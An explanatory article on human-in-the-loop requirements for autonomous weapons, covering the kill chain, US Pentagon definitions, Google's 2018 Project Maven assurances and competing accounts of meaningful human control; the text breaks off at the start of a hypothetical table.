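# Human-in-the-loop requirements for autonomous weapons

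## How a strike is decided and where a person can stand in it

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule, or sometimes only a promise, that a weapon will not attack a target until a person has acted to authorise the attack. Governments put such requirements into military policy, and companies put them into contracts. Diplomats at the United Nations have argued for more than a decade about whether a treaty should limit weapons that attack without a person's approval. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select targets and use force against them without further intervention by a person. Some of these weapons have been in service for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. More recently, software has taken over a large share of the work of finding targets and preparing strikes, so a person may approve an attack and still have contributed little to it.

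### The kill chain

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it. US doctrine has six, which Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* lists as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through a series of exercises. The system is targeting software that grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017. The study reports that soldiers practised a slightly different six steps: identifying potential targets, locating them, filtering them down to the lawful ones, prioritising those, assigning them to firing units, and firing. Unlike the doctrinal list, this one makes the legal filter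 a separate step.

Suppose a satellite photographs a tank at the edge of a wood. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in images, picks out the shape, which appears inside a yellow box on an analyst's screen. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this display and notes that analysts remain responsible for validating the labels. So in the identifying step, the analyst has to check that the box holds a tank and not a tractor or an inflatable decoy. Locating the tank means fixing its coordinates and finding out whether it is still there, since the photograph may be hours old.

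Next, somebody has to decide whether the tank is a lawful target, considering whose it is, whether its crew has surrendered and who lives in the farmhouse behind the wood. If it is, somebody has to weigh it against the other targets on the list, which might include a rocket launcher ten kilometres away that is about to fire. Software also helps assign the target to a unit. CSIS explains that an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or launchers that could make the strike, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user then orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result.

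These steps call for different kinds of competence. Whether an object is a tank is a question of fact, and testers can count how often a model gets it wrong. Deciding whether the tank can lawfully be hit requires legal judgement about the particular circumstances, and its priority depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. Errors also carry over from one step to the next. If the yellow box surrounds a tractor, even a perfect choice of launcher results in a strike on a tractor. An officer who joins at the last step has to take most of the output of the previous five on trust, unless there is time to go back over it.

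### In, on and out of the loop

With a *human in the loop*, the weapon does not engage a target until a person authorises the strike. Software may find a tank, place it on the map and match it with a rocket launcher, but the launcher does not fire until an officer gives the order. If the officer is unsure or the radio fails, there is no strike.

With a *human on the loop*, the machine engages by itself unless a supervising person stops it. For example, the launcher might fire at the tank after thirty seconds unless the officer cancels. If the officer is unsure and does nothing, or the radio fails, the strike goes ahead, whereas with a human in the loop it would not. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, examined what this supervision requires with the help of outside robotics experts. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy,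 artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as a permanent communication link.

With a *human out of the loop*, no person can authorise or stop an individual engagement once the system is active. Suppose a crew launches a loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area in search of a target. It carries a stored description of what a tank looks like and dives on whichever tank it finds. People choose to launch it and choose the area and the description, but nobody decides that this particular tank should be hit at this moment. Loitering munitions with such a mode already exist for attacking radars, which they recognise by their radio signals.

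The phrase "in the loop" doesn't specify at which of the six steps a person acts. In May 2026, Tamara Rozouvan of the defence publisher Janes spoke with representatives of Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System's software. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company can automate parts of the system so that an operator approves a target and the software makes the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. In that arrangement, a person is in the loop at the filtering step and need not act again before the weapon fires. In the exercises Probasco studied, the software instead sent a strike request up the chain of command for approval, which can put several people between the yellow box and the launcher.

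The arrangement can also change over time. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg reporters read the document, and their article, published by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, quotes the doctrine's description of current practice as systems "in which a human initiates actions". The doctrine also describes an expected move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in the terms above is a shift from in the loop towards on the loop.

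### Three classes of system

The loop describes what people do, while three other terms classify the equipment. A *decision-support system* is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not release a weapon. Probasco places the Maven Smart System in this class. A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, engages only targets that a person has selected. An *autonomous weapon system*, as defined above, can select targets itself.

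The most widely quoted definitions of the two weapon classes come from US Directive 3000.09, whose current text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its autonomous class includes weapons that operators can override, so it covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop. The 2023 revision dropped the word "human" before "operator" in the definition. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the change, but also noted that the glossary defines an operator as a person, so the substance is the same.

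The Department of Defense treats a weapon as semi-autonomous as long as an operator keeps control over the selection of targets. The weapon may still identify and track potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose the moment to fire, and steer itself through the last part of its flight (terminal guidance). The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether an operator selects its target. If an officer studies an image, picks out a tank by a wood and launches a missile that homes in on it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the officer instead sends the missile into the same valley to hit any tank of that model it comes across, it is an autonomous weapon. The directive also allows an operator to select a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank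 of a given model.

An operator's choice of target can go out of date before the weapon strikes. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the chance that only the chosen targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If the chosen tank has driven off and another has taken its place, the missile may destroy a tank that nobody chose. The missile would still count as semi-autonomous, because the definition covers what a weapon "is intended to" engage.

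Noah Tan raises a further difficulty in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), published on the law and policy site *Just Security*. In his example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one at a time. The commander selected the formation, but the drones would have to identify on their own which tanks had belonged to it, and Tan thinks this would arguably break the chain of human judgement. The commander makes less of the final choice as the time between selection and impact grows and the search area widens.

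### Why the definitions are disputed

Autonomy is hard to define partly for technical reasons. Some engineers call a machine "automatic" if it repeats fixed actions, "automated" if it adjusts to feedback from its surroundings, and "autonomous" if it adds some analysis of its own situation. The ICRC concluded in 2019 that there is "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems". Engineers also now describe some systems as merely automated that they once considered autonomous. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* compares the range to that of cars, where cruise control automates one part of driving but leaves the car far from self-driving.

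The rest of the dispute is about which weapons a definition should cover. The ICRC (2016) recorded that some participants prefer a narrow definition tied to the weapons that cause most concern. Some narrow definitions separate "highly automated" weapons from autonomous ones. A broad definition includes ship defences that have shot at missiles for years with little controversy, and governments will be reluctant to accept rules that threaten these systems. But if the definition excludes highly automated weapons, a government could exempt a worrying new weapon from the rules by calling it highly automated.

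The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that, once a person has activated them, use force when something in the environment matches a general target profile. The definition does not require artificial intelligence, and it covers landmines, because the soldier who lays a mine does not choose who will step on it. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to mines, although the Pentagon's law-of-war manual acknowledged in 2015 that they may count as rudimentary autonomous weapons. The choice of definition greatly changes how many weapons count as autonomous. The ICRC cites a 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that found 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some aspect of targeting. Only 49 of them met the ICRC's definition, and another 50 recognised targets automatically but left the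 decision to attack to an operator.

Definitions also differ on what counts as the "weapon." The ICRC leaves decision-support software out of its definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the AI-enabled kill chain, meaning the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, should itself count as a weapon system. In the tank example, if the weapon is the rocket launcher, then an officer who approves the software's suggestion has selected the target, and the launcher is at most semi-autonomous. If the weapon is the whole chain, the software may have selected the target, and a quick tap on a screen is weak evidence that the officer did. The American definitions may also change, because a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

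### What the law asks, and of whom

A decision to attack must comply with the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, which the ICRC says applies to AI as it does to every other means of warfare. Three of its duties matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. *Precautions* require attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. These duties bind people, and the treaty text addresses some of them to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC holds that commanders and combatants must judge for themselves whether an attack is lawful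 and remain accountable for that judgement, even when machines carry out technical tasks.

A tank is a military objective by its nature. A farm lorry becomes one only through its use, and may stop being one an hour later. A soldier who climbs out of the tank to surrender gains protection at once. With a person in the loop, somebody can at least look at such facts shortly before the strike. The user of an autonomous weapon has to assess them at activation, and by the ICRC's reading must make sure that every strike the weapon could make will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. That is manageable for a gun guarding a ship on the open sea but very hard for a munition searching a town. In a 2023 passage that the ICRC quotes, the UN's expert group on these weapons agreed that control is necessary to comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions, but the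 passage does not specify how much control.

### What a promise of human input covers

Officials often respond to concerns about AI in targeting by saying that humans remain involved. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Asked about the revised targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions", NDTV reported.

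Read literally, the admiral's promise rules out the munition that hunts for any tank matching its description. It also rules out the launcher that fires after thirty seconds unless someone objects, provided that failing to object does not count as a decision. It allows approval by an officer who studies the image for ten minutes and telephones a lawyer, but also by one who sees only a yellow box and approves it, along with forty others, before the next batch arrives. Supporters of a stricter standard, meaningful human control, would accept the first officer's approval and doubt the second's. The Pentagon official's version is looser than the admiral's, because it depends on who decides which decisions are critical. When a government or a company promises "human input", which strikes does that rule out, and how little may the person do in the rest?

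## Google and Project Maven in 2018: the claim that a person would always have to fire

In March 2018 Google gave an assurance of human input for software it was supplying to the Pentagon. The assurance was easy to honour that spring because the software labelled objects in drone video and could not fire anything. Much has since become public about what the project's leaders wanted the software for and what happened to it after Google left, so the assurance can now be checked against later events.

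### The backlog of drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on April 26, 2017 with a short memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (Department of Defense, 2017). Drones were filming far more than analysts could watch. The Intercept (2018) put the fleet at 1,100 aircraft, and *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) mentions five people who stared at drone video all day and still missed a lot. Work wanted algorithms to "augment or automate" the video analysis for the campaign against the Islamic State. The team would begin with software that detected objects, classified them and alerted analysts, and would add it to existing military programmes in 90-day sprints. The memo contains no rule about weapons or who must approve a strike.

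Marine Colonel Drew Cukor ran the project day to day. In the summer of 2017 he told a technology conference that its immediate focus was 38 classes of object, according to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. He hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work.

A detector of this kind learns from footage in which people have marked each truck by hand. Training adjusts the software until it marks trucks in roughly the same places. In use, it examines the video one still frame at a time. The detector would find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, so the marks flickered on and off. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote the book *Project Maven* (2026), told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that this annoyed the first users, analysts at a base in Somalia, who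 soon stopped using it. The team also had to decide whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, since a blob might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported strong praise from military users, but Manson's book gives a much less flattering account. Kraus (2026) reports in a review of the book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, that operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first, and more than half of its detections were wrong even after they had begun to find it useful.

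Google said its contribution was TensorFlow, a free software library for building and training such detectors. Cukor wanted more than that. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor had first hoped for DeepMind, Google's best-known AI laboratory, and then for the research group Google Brain, but got nowhere with either. Google Cloud, which was looking for customers, took the job. Cukor expected it to write detection algorithms and to build a "Google Earth for war", a map showing the coordinates of whatever the algorithms found. Google told its employees that the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2019) reported that leaks later showed executives saw the potential for $250 million a year.

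### What Google and the Pentagon said

News of the work spread on an internal Google mailing list, and in early March 2018 *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made it public on the technology site Gizmodo. A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only", and described the work as a pilot that applied open-source software to unclassified data. Google confirmed the wording to Fortune, which reported it the same day in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (Vanian, 2018). eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* (2018) also quotes it, from an emailed statement of March 7.

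According to the first half of that sentence, a person looks at the images the tool flags. Anyone who saw the tool at work could check that. "Non-offensive uses only" is about what the military does after that person has looked, which could not be verified by examining the software.

In spring 2018, the New York Times reported that Google and the Pentagon had also said the company's products would not create an autonomous weapon able to fire without a human operator. Cukor had made a different promise the summer before, telling the conference that AI "will not be selecting a target" in combat "any time soon".

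These assurances cover different steps of the kill chain. If software chose every target and an officer only pressed the button, the assurance in the New York Times would still hold, because the weapon could not fire without a person, but Cukor's would not. Cukor's was also a forecast that covered only a limited time. In the same talk, he said that people and computers would work together "to increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which is hard to reconcile with a purely non-offensive purpose.

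### The protest and Google's withdrawal

Employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel Maven and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reports more than 3,100 signatures in early April, including those of dozens of senior engineers. The total later passed 4,000, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018). The policy they wanted would have ruled out building rifles as well as autonomous drones, so an assurance that a person would do the firing did not address their objection.

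In April, Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, told a staff meeting that she was sorry the company had signed the contract before it had guidelines for such work. Fortune (2018), citing the news site Defense One, reported that she also promised ethical principles before Google took on any similar project. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics signed a petition of their own, according to the Arms Control Association. On June 1, Google announced that it would let the contract expire in March 2019.

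Google published the principles six days later, and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, traced them to the months of debate over Maven. In the text reproduced by GeekWire, Google ruled out weapons and anything else made or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". The ban doesn't mention human operators, so it clearly covers a missile whether or not a person controls it. It is much less clear whether the ban covers Maven, because injury is not the main purpose of a program that labels trucks, and it is debatable whether a label that leads to a strike "directly" facilitates injury.

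Google also ruled out surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In Stanford CIS's *Google Backtracks, Says Its AI Will Not Be Used for Weapons*, Peter Asaro, who co-wrote an open letter against the contract, objected that states dispute what those norms are, even for drone surveillance. Because the principles were company policy, Google could change them on its own, and it dropped the commitment on weapons in 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Google has since pushed through a new Pentagon deal over strong opposition from employees.

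### What Maven's leaders wanted

Maven was presented publicly as a project for sorting video, and people involved said at the time that it had nothing to do with targeting. But Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, writes that Cukor and his backers wanted "from the outset" to use AI to target people and objects. She told Bateman that Cukor had imagined an operator clicking a white dot on a screen to take the coordinates and aim a weapon at them. She told Hendrix that even at the beginning the team was trying to put its algorithms aboard drones, and maybe missiles.

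*Rules of engagement* (Cullen 2026), another review of the book, describes two conditions Cukor set. People would still make the final decisions about targeting, and the laws of war would govern AI as they govern other ways of fighting. The first condition allows a great deal of automation. Software could find a truck, rank it above other targets and propose a missile, as long as a person made the final choice. So "human review" fairly described what he intended, but "non-offensive" did not.

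Work, who signed Project Maven's founding memo, saw a use for AI well beyond relieving tired analysts. He told Manson that for him AI had always been about pursuing autonomy, which he divided into two kinds. "Autonomy at rest" was software that identifies targets and pairs them with weapons, and "autonomy on the move" was robots that cross the front line ahead of the soldiers.

Manson's evidence comes largely from interviews that participants gave years later, and people who have watched a project succeed tend to remember having planned it that way. Kraus also suggests that some of them may have given Manson a selective account. But this part of her account is more believable because the participants did not benefit from admitting to aims that officials had denied.

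### An analyst's aid or part of a weapon

Defenders of the project could point out that Maven was a decision-support system. It marked objects such as trucks in video to help analysts see where to look, and the crews and commanders who had ordered strikes before Maven still ordered them afterwards. When Work launched the project, Breaking Defense (2017) said it was not "an AI with its finger on the launch button".

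Better labels might also save lives. In August 2021 an American drone strike killed ten civilians during the withdrawal from Kabul. Maven had no part in it. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who said the ten would have been alive if the effort to put AI on drone video had not been delayed, and who blamed Google for the delay. Nobody can test that claim. It also assumes that a label would have corrected the mistake, but a detector can correctly mark a car without identifying the driver. One Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives and "don't really specify how".

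Critics focused on how the military intended to use the video. According to The Intercept, the Pentagon had asked bidders for software that would help analysts "better target bombing strikes against the Islamic State". The Center for Public Integrity described the project as an effort to help analysts pick out military targets. If an analyst finds a truck because the software marked it, and a missile then destroys the truck, the software has contributed to the first step of the kill chain. VentureBeat added that people can use a tool for purposes other than its intended one, citing the bomb-disposal robot used to kill a gunman in Dallas in 2016. The Arms Control Association thought that Google's work could help create the conditions for fully autonomous drone strikes.

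The two sides agree on most of the facts, including that the tool could not fire but its output could lead someone else to do so. During one live American raid, a Maven algorithm did an analyst's job by spotting a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. The defenders are right that such a tool is not a weapon by itself, but the critics argue more convincingly that its uses can still be offensive.

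### Five kinds of guarantee

If labels can lead to strikes, it matters what ensures that a person fires. Suppose a detector has marked a pickup truck and an armed drone is circling above it. At least five things could prevent the drone from firing until a person acts, and some are much easier to undo than others.

The detector may have no connection to a weapon and only display its output on a screen. Whoever has the software can build that connection, which takes engineers and testing but may not require the original developer's consent. Google could hardly withhold consent for TensorFlow, since anyone may reuse and modify open-source code. Even without a connection, an operator can read a truck's position off the screen and pass it to the weapon's crew.

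A *hardware consent switch* is harder to bypass. It sits in the firing circuit and blocks current to the missile's release until somebody presses it. Removing it means rewiring each weapon, which is slow and leaves evidence that an inspector could find. The switch protects less on a remotely flown drone, because the crew's button is on the ground and the command travels by radio, so the release also depends on software aboard the aircraft. On any weapon, the switch ensures only that somebody pressed it, and that person may never have looked at the target.

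With a *software permission*, the program withholds the command to fire until an authorised user approves. The crew may not notice any difference from a hardware switch, but an administrator can remove the approval step by changing a setting, and an update can apply the change to a whole fleet overnight. The administrator can also weaken the step without removing it, for example by letting one approval cover a list of forty trucks.

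A *military order* forbids the crew to let the equipment fire on its own, but leaves it able to do so. Because disobedience is punished, an order can work well while it is in force. But the commander who gave it, or a superior, can easily cancel it, and will be most tempted to when an enemy attacks faster than people can respond. American officials often speak as though a general order of this kind existed. Manson pointed out to Hendrix that the Pentagon has no policy of always having a human in the loop, only one of "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

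A *contract term* is a promise between the government and a supplier. The two can amend it, and it lapses when the contract ends unless they agree otherwise. While it is in force, the supplier can object to a breach only if it learns of one, and Manson says that nobody has access to the full use of their tools in a classified setting. Google's 2026 contract describes its AI as "not intended for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and The Decoder cites the lawyer Charlie Bullock's view that such language has no legal force.

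### What the 2018 assurance rested on

Google's assurance depended on its software not being connected to a weapon. The software marked video for an analyst, so nobody needed a switch or a permission to stop it from firing, and the company's statement mentioned neither. Cukor's condition came closest to a military order, but as far as Manson's account shows, it was his own conviction, and he left the project in late 2021.

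The contract may also have limited how the Pentagon could use the software, since "for non-offensive uses only" sounds like a contract term. But a Pentagon spokesperson told Conger and Cameron that the project did not comment on contract details. When a reporter for The Intercept (2019) requested documents on Google's role under the Freedom of Information Act, the department found 5,000 relevant pages and withheld them all, citing, among other grounds, a law that protects information about the security of critical infrastructure. So outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon ever promised Google anything about how it would use the software.

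Maven was not connected to a weapon in 2018, but a later version could be. The poor quality of its detections gave people a further reason to stay involved, because nobody can safely act on detections without checking them when more than half are wrong. As the detector improves, that reason weakens and analysts may check less and less, but "flags images for human review" would still be an accurate description of the tool.

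The assurance also did not cover other systems the military might build with the same technology. A drone that hunts for trucks by itself needs a component that recognises trucks, and a detector built for analysts is a reasonable place to start. Manson told Hendrix that the Pentagon later worked on adapting Maven's algorithms so that attack drones could recognise Chinese ships. The effort did not go well. Sea spray on a lens could make the algorithm lose track of a ship, and the drone makers thought their own software was good enough. Maven's main line of development, meanwhile, led to the targeting software of the Maven Smart System.

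Google's departure did little to stop Maven from using its technology. In an email that The Intercept obtained in 2019, Kent Walker, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that another technology company would take over the work and run part of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's algorithms had by then supported Maven's work in Afghanistan, according to Kraus, and the Maven team kept using them after the contract ended. A different company maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought that company and stopped its work on Maven.

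## Meaningful human control: what a person needs for an approval to count

In 2018 Google promised human review but set no standard for it. Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons, had already proposed one in *Killer Robots* (2013). The paper was a reply to the British government, which had just told Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But in its 2011 doctrine, the Ministry of Defence had described a drone that searches an area and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and had called it "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire on the evidence of its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal.

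The government's promise ruled out very little, because somebody always sets the limits of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. Article 36 asked instead for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks and named three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack need information about the target area, why a particular object was suggested as a target, the aim of the mission, and the effects the weapon will have in that area. A person must start the attack by a positive act. And those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

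The words "individual attacks" matter as much as "meaningful". One attack can cover several objects, but Article 36 held that control ends when a weapon moves on to further attacks that each need fresh thought. The law of war requires people to judge each attack. A later paper, Article 36 (2016), warns that if armed forces let one "attack" grow to cover a whole region for a week, somebody will approve it without anyone having looked at the particular street where the bomb falls.

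The 2016 paper also contains the group's best-known point, that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the weapon in any substantial sense. Yet that person fully satisfies a human-in-the-loop rule, because the weapon would not have fired without the press.

### What the person has to know

*Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) uses an example from Peter Asaro to show that having a person press the button is not enough for meaningful control. In the example, someone must press a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Each press fires a weapon, but the person knows nothing about the target or the consequences. Horowitz and Scharre argue that control requires informed, conscious decisions, and enough information about the target, the weapon and the circumstances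 to make sure that the action is lawful. They add that developers must design and test the weapon so that people can control it, and that operators need proper training.

A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range acts on a signal from a machine and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as control. The pilot knows what the sensors can detect and what the missile will do, and can judge that this shot would be a mistake. So an approval can count even if it is made quickly and relies on a screen.

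Horowitz and Scharre reject a stricter version from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, which in 2014 demanded "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area. They reject it because commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. Article 36 used the word "adequate", which Horowitz and Scharre take to mean enough for an informed judgement about lawfulness. A person doesn't need complete information, because people can rely on others' decisions, though not blindly.

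They looked at how armed forces use weapons today, concluded that control was meaningful "in one sense or another" in every case, and built their definition from what the cases had in common. A definition made that way can't be used to show that an accepted practice involves too little human control.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from moral responsibility instead of military practice. It adapts a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may see an excellent reason to go outside and help a stranger but be unable to, because the process that produces their behaviour does not respond to that reason. The paper treats a weapon and its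 operators together as such a process, and sets two conditions for it to meet.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call the first condition *tracking*. The system has to respond to the facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those changed. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a lorry if it carries rockets, but not if there are children in the back. The system tracks that reason only if it would strike in the first case and hold off in the second. A correct result in one case doesn't prove this. They cite a program that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A detector of army lorries could also pass its tests by relying on the background, then fail in a different landscape.

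*Tracing* requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. That person may have acted long before the strike. Responsibility for a drunk driver's crash, for example, traces back to the decision to drink before driving, even though the driver may have been incapable of judgement at the moment of the crash.

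At least one person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know exactly how limited their system is but assume that commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overrate the system because they have had too little training. Everyone has acted in good faith, but nobody satisfies the tracing condition, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

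The theory allows that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do terrible things. A commander who knowingly picks an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack controls it and is guilty. The theory also does not require a person at the moment of attack. A system could select targets alone if it reliably responded to human reasons and someone who understood it had sent it out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that existing systems could respond this reliably in the disorder of a modern battlefield. Asaro and some other critics of these weapons want a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens, however good the machine is.

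### One person or a whole organisation

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who spoke with more than 50 people involved in military targeting, doubts that the moment of firing is the right place to look for meaningful human control. In a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have approved the target before take-off. The pilot receives the target's description and coordinates, an estimate of the likely harm to civilians and a recommended mix of weapons. Once the aircraft is in range, a computer indicates the best moment for release and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals guide the bomb. The pilot never sees the compound or makes a legal assessment.

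Judged alone, the pilot looks much like the person with the light bulb, even though no autonomous weapon is involved. Ekelhof concludes that, because control is spread over many people at different stages, we should ask whether the organisation controls its critical decisions. Her later article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

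She is right about the pilot, but spreading control out works only if somebody in the chain checks the target. In her example, the staff on the ground did. If software proposes the compound, three people could approve it without any of them examining it. A busy staff officer may accept it because the software is usually right, a lawyer because the staff officer approved it, and the pilot because the lawyer did.

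Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, goes further than Ekelhof and argues that in many situations forces could lawfully use weapons that find targets without direct human input, provided they follow steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can exercise control in advance, but they doubt that the present procedures suffice, because a commander would have to assess, among much else, the weapon's accuracy, the presence of civilians and the risk that an enemy has tampered with the software. A commander may be unable to do all this even if a rule assigns responsibility for it.

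Limiting how and where an autonomous weapon is used also makes the commander's decision easier. In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that governments use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, limit the area, duration and scale of their use, and keep them out of places where civilians are present. It also wanted people to supervise the weapons and be able to switch them off in time, and it called for a ban on those that target people or behave unpredictably. The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2020) had earlier worked with the ICRC on what type and degree of control is needed in practice.

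Limits on area and duration matter because they affect how well anyone can foresee what the weapon will encounter. A munition that may search fifty square kilometres for six hours has 25 times the area and 36 times the duration of one that may search two square kilometres for ten minutes. Together, these give 900 times as much opportunity for something unexpected, such as a school bus, to enter the search area. Article 36 drew the same conclusion about area and duration in 2016, but noted that a large area of open sea may be easier to understand than a small area of land.

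### Conditions an inspector could check

Put together, these accounts yield six conditions, and evidence can show whether each one holds.

The reviewer has to understand what the system reacts to, how often it is wrong and in which circumstances. A certificate from a training course is weak evidence of this. A better test gives operators a set of scenes, including decoys and unfamiliar terrain, and asks them to predict what the software will do before they see its output. Developers would also have to produce test results from places like the one where the force intends to use the system, because a classifier can rely on the background instead of the object, as one did when it identified wolves by the snow around them.

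*Independent information on the target* means information that could contradict the software. If the reviewer sees only the picture the software analysed, with a box already drawn on it, a decoy that fooled the software may well fool the reviewer too. An inspector would look in the file for a second source, such as a fresh drone pass or a report from troops nearby, and check that it does not derive from the same picture.

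The *time* a person needs depends on the case, so no fixed minimum works for all of them. A fighter pilot needs fewer seconds than someone examining a house. The force can measure how long trained people take to find known errors in the same kind of case, then use timestamps to compare that with how long each review took. The number of recommendations per reviewer per shift also helps, because people tire.

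*Authority and freedom to refuse* is harder to document. A reviewer can have written authority to say no but be unable to use it because of a daily quota or an impatient superior. Inspectors would want to see actual refusals and what happened afterward to the targets and to the people who refused. Article 36 made a related point about law in 2013, arguing that choosing to comply has value only if the person was free to choose otherwise.

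The *ability to stop the attack* depends on equipment. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for software weapons that also suits physical ones. A system scores 0 if it has no means of aborting, 0.5 if the abort signal needs a channel that may fail in use, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Testing a drone with its radio jammed would show which score it should get. Nobody can recall a shell or an unguided bomb, so for those weapons the condition can apply only up to release, and the last check has to come shortly before it.

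Finally, an approval needs *a record that allows blame*. It should identify who approved the strike, what was on the screen, which software version was running and what other information the person had. Nayak and colleagues give full marks only if a body outside the unit can review the log. Tracing also requires the name of a person who understands the system and has accepted responsibility for its use. An inspector can ask for that name before any attack.

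Nayak and colleagues add such scores up, with weights they describe as illustrative, but they say each component needs its own check because a high total can hide a low score. In their calculation, a system with perfect scores for understanding, prediction, time and audit but only 0.60 for the ability to override it totals 0.88. That is just above their threshold of 0.875 for one class of target, although their standard for override alone is about 0.93. The six conditions here also need separate checks, because a good log does not protect the people in a house that nobody had time to examine.

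### Two reviewers: an example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, a decision-support system recommends 1,000 targets, and 100 of them are wrong. One reviewer has ten minutes for each recommendation and catches 60 of the wrong ones. Another has twenty seconds for each and catches 10. For simplicity, neither reviewer rejects a correct recommendation, and every approval leads to a strike.

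| | No reviewer | Twenty seconds each | Ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
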